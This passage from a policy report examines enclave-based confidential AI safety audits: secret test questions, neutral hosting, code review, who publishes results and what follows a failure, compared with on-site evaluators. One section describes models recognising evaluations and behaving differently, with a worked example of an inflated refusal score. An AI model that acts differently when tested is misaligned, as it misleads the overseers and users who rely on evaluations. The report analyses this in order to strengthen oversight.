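Secrecy also makes a bad test harder to notice. Researchers regularly find wrong answers and ambiguous questions in public benchmarks, because anyone can read them. When a benchmark is secret, the public depends on whoever approved it to catch these errors. The UK institute partly addresses this problem by writing down its methods, scoring rules and the general form of its report before it gets access to a model. An evaluator could publish a hash of that plan before the test and release the plan itself once the questions are no longer in use.

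Of the demonstrations, only the Gemini pilots used confidential questions written to measure safety. No results have been published, so outsiders can't judge how well the questions measured it.

### When a model recognises a test

Even good questions can give a false result if the model behaves differently under test. Gasser et al. write that there is now direct evidence that frontier models can tell when they are being evaluated and for what purpose. A language model may change its behavior without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to reduce emissions during tests.

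Let $r$ be the share of harmful requests that a model recognises as part of a test, and suppose it refuses all of those. Let $q$ be the share of the remaining requests that it refuses. Its score is then

$$r + (1 - r)\,q$$

If the model recognises 90% of the requests as tests and refuses them all, but refuses only 60% of the rest, it scores 96%. With real users, it would refuse 60%. Every measurement and signature from the enclave would be genuine, but the score would still greatly overstate how often the model refuses real users.

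An enclave can't prevent a model from recognizing a test, because it hides the questions from the company and the host but not from the model, which has to read them. If anything, sealing the test removes some ways of detecting the problem. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need deeper access, including to a model's internals, because a deceptive model could look harmless in tests and act differently once deployed. An evaluator who receives only an overall score couldn't tell that the model had recognized the test. An evaluator who can read the answers may see it mentioned there, and one who can examine the model's internal activity may find signs of it that don't appear in the answers.

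No demonstration reported checking for this. GPT-2 was surely too weak for it to matter, but it would be reasonable to ask about Gemini.

### A host that neither side controls

The model and the test then need somewhere to run. Among the demonstrations, only the Gemini pilots had real secrets on both sides, and the model owner hosted those pilots.

A regulator could require an independent cloud company to host audits, but finding one would be difficult because Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop their own AI models and have invested in other AI companies. A government could run the machine itself if model owners would trust it with their weights. Within one country, the law can reduce the remaining risk, because a host that tampered with an audit could face inspectors and a court.

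Rival countries can't rely on each other's courts. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sets out what such countries would need to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The central element is a neutral data centre that the countries would build, maintain and guard together, and in which neither could read the other's data. Each country's own data centres would produce cryptographic commitments about the computations they run. The country would then reveal the data only inside the neutral centre, where software would check that it matches the commitments and run the other side's secret tests on it. Both sides would review the code, inspect all the hardware and keep monitoring it to rule out physical attacks.

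The chips would remain a problem because, as Harack and colleagues note, nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. All the enclaves in the four demonstrations used chips from American companies, so a Chinese inspector would have to accept an American company's signature as proof. Harack and colleagues suggest an alternative: network equipment that makes commitments about all the traffic between machines. The two countries could manufacture this simpler hardware together in older factories. They could also run it alongside the enclaves, so that cheating would require defeating both systems.

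According to the report, rules about computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Verifying them is more demanding than a domestic audit, and none of the enclave demonstrations attempted it.

Harack and colleagues also describe a problem for any regime with secret tests. The model owner has to know that the evaluator's hidden code measures what the evaluator claims and doesn't serve some other purpose, such as spying. They call for open work on "meta-evaluations", methods for showing this without revealing the code, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

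### Reviewers who can approve the code

Somebody on each side has to decide whether the software in the enclave is safe. These reviewers need to understand attestation and model-serving software, and how the two fail when combined. Expertise in biological weapons or model behaviour is little help in making that decision.

In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (2026), Kang and colleagues examined six enclave-based AI services and found nine recurring kinds of failure that an audit regime would have to catch. In some cases, verification could succeed even though the service was running the wrong model, or nothing proved that the main processor and the GPU had worked on the same request. In November 2026, the enclave company Phala disclosed that an attacker had been able to read users' requests even though the hardware worked as designed.

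Kang proposes replacing some of the human review with mathematical proof. One of the tools, Bastion, proves that a compiled program for running a Llama 2 model can't create or change files and can send output only through one private channel. The proof holds whatever the weights are, so in principle an evaluator could check it without seeing them. This would be stronger than OpenMined's allow-list because it covers the finished program. But Kang is presenting his own project, and the program, llama2.c, is deliberately simple. Google's model server is presumably far larger.

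The demonstrations supplied reviewers only in part, since the evaluators in the Gemini pilots could not inspect all of Google's code.

A permanent regime would need many more reviewers and a way to tell good ones from bad. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States. They also want rules that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, suggests that a government assessor might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies. That argument is quite strong for code review, because a small permanent team could learn each company's software once and afterwards check only the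 changes.

### Who sees the result

In the Cambridge design, the enclave publishes scores automatically, which gives a company no chance to object, but the researchers tested a public model with no company involved. AVERI gave its findings to Google in confidence. Neither case shows what happens when an evaluator wants to publish a result that the model's owner wants to hide.

OpenAI's recent agreement with Apollo Research deals with that conflict more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.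 If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

An audit in an enclave could use similar rules, with less to dispute, because an overall score reveals hardly anything about the weights. A company would therefore have few legitimate reasons to withhold the score. The evaluator may have better reasons to do so. If it announced publicly that one model was unusually good at helping with biological weapons, criminals would know which model to use. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

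### What happens if the model fails

In the demonstrations, nothing depended on the score. Nobody set a pass mark, and Google could have continued to sell Gemini whatever AVERI found.

Amodei's outline would let the government block a model's release and its use inside the company, following a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Under the much weaker framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not stop the release, and if it missed a deadline the company could go ahead. An enclave could make that deadline harder to meet. The UK institute allows one to two weeks for a round of automated tests, including the report, and several weeks for its most thorough ones. Negotiations over code would add to that time, and a company in a hurry would gain from dragging them out.

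If an audit regime could block models, companies would also appeal its decisions. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors in an audit. A company that has lost billions of dollars in sales because of a secret test will ask to see the questions, and a court may well agree. The evaluator could show the questions to an independent expert instead, or retire them after each contested failure and write new ones. The rules should specify which option applies, and what score counts as a failure, before the first test.

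The UK institute wrote that the science was too young for its evaluations to certify a model as safe. The same caution applies to automatically passing or banning a model based on its results. For now, a bad result would be better used to start a closer investigation.

### Could contracts and on-site evaluators do the job?

With so much missing, enclaves may not be worth the trouble, since government institutes already test frontier models without them. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has evaluated more than 30 models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. CEPA's writer, who holds a Google policy fellowship, concedes that the institute can't impose decisions on anyone.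 Still, the institute has a far better record of making models safer than any enclave project.

The institute relies on guarantees that companies won't log its questions. The risk of a scandal deters a large company from breaking such a promise to a government, but companies can also break promises through carelessness. Kang lists several failures that came to light in November 2026. The security company Dragos reported privacy failures at several AI providers, some involving requests sent under zero data retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list. The software company Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract forbidding it. The Chinese developer MiniMax admitted that a security system had saved links from users' prompts and later opened them.

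These cases show that a contract is weak evidence of what a provider's software does, though they concern ordinary customers and don't show that a leading developer has misused an evaluator's questions. The MiniMax case is especially relevant because a security system kept the material, and a company might not think of that as data retention. An enclave would prevent that kind of accident if its software were properly checked, but the Phala incident shows that poor checking could let it happen.

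Evaluators who work on site get much more than answers to questions. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased checkpoints, and talk to the engineers. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. These teams might discover that a company ignores its own alarms, which an enclave test could not. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

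Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection to relying on such arrangements in its title. Evaluators with access must still produce findings that other people have reason to believe. Apollo Research, which benefits from on-site work, accepts much of this in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the field's independence and its science. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

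Brundage and colleagues define assurance levels that help to compare the two approaches. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally. Level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

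A confidential test in an enclave has features of more than one level. It covers a single model, which is typical of level 1, but it proves what ran without relying on the company's word, which is the kind of evidence the top levels need. On-site evaluators can examine the whole company, as level 2 requires, but they may depend on the company to show them the right systems. The two methods would work better together. Someone on site could watch the machine for physical tampering and compare the hash of the model in the enclave with that of the model the company uses, while the enclave kept the test questions from the company's staff.
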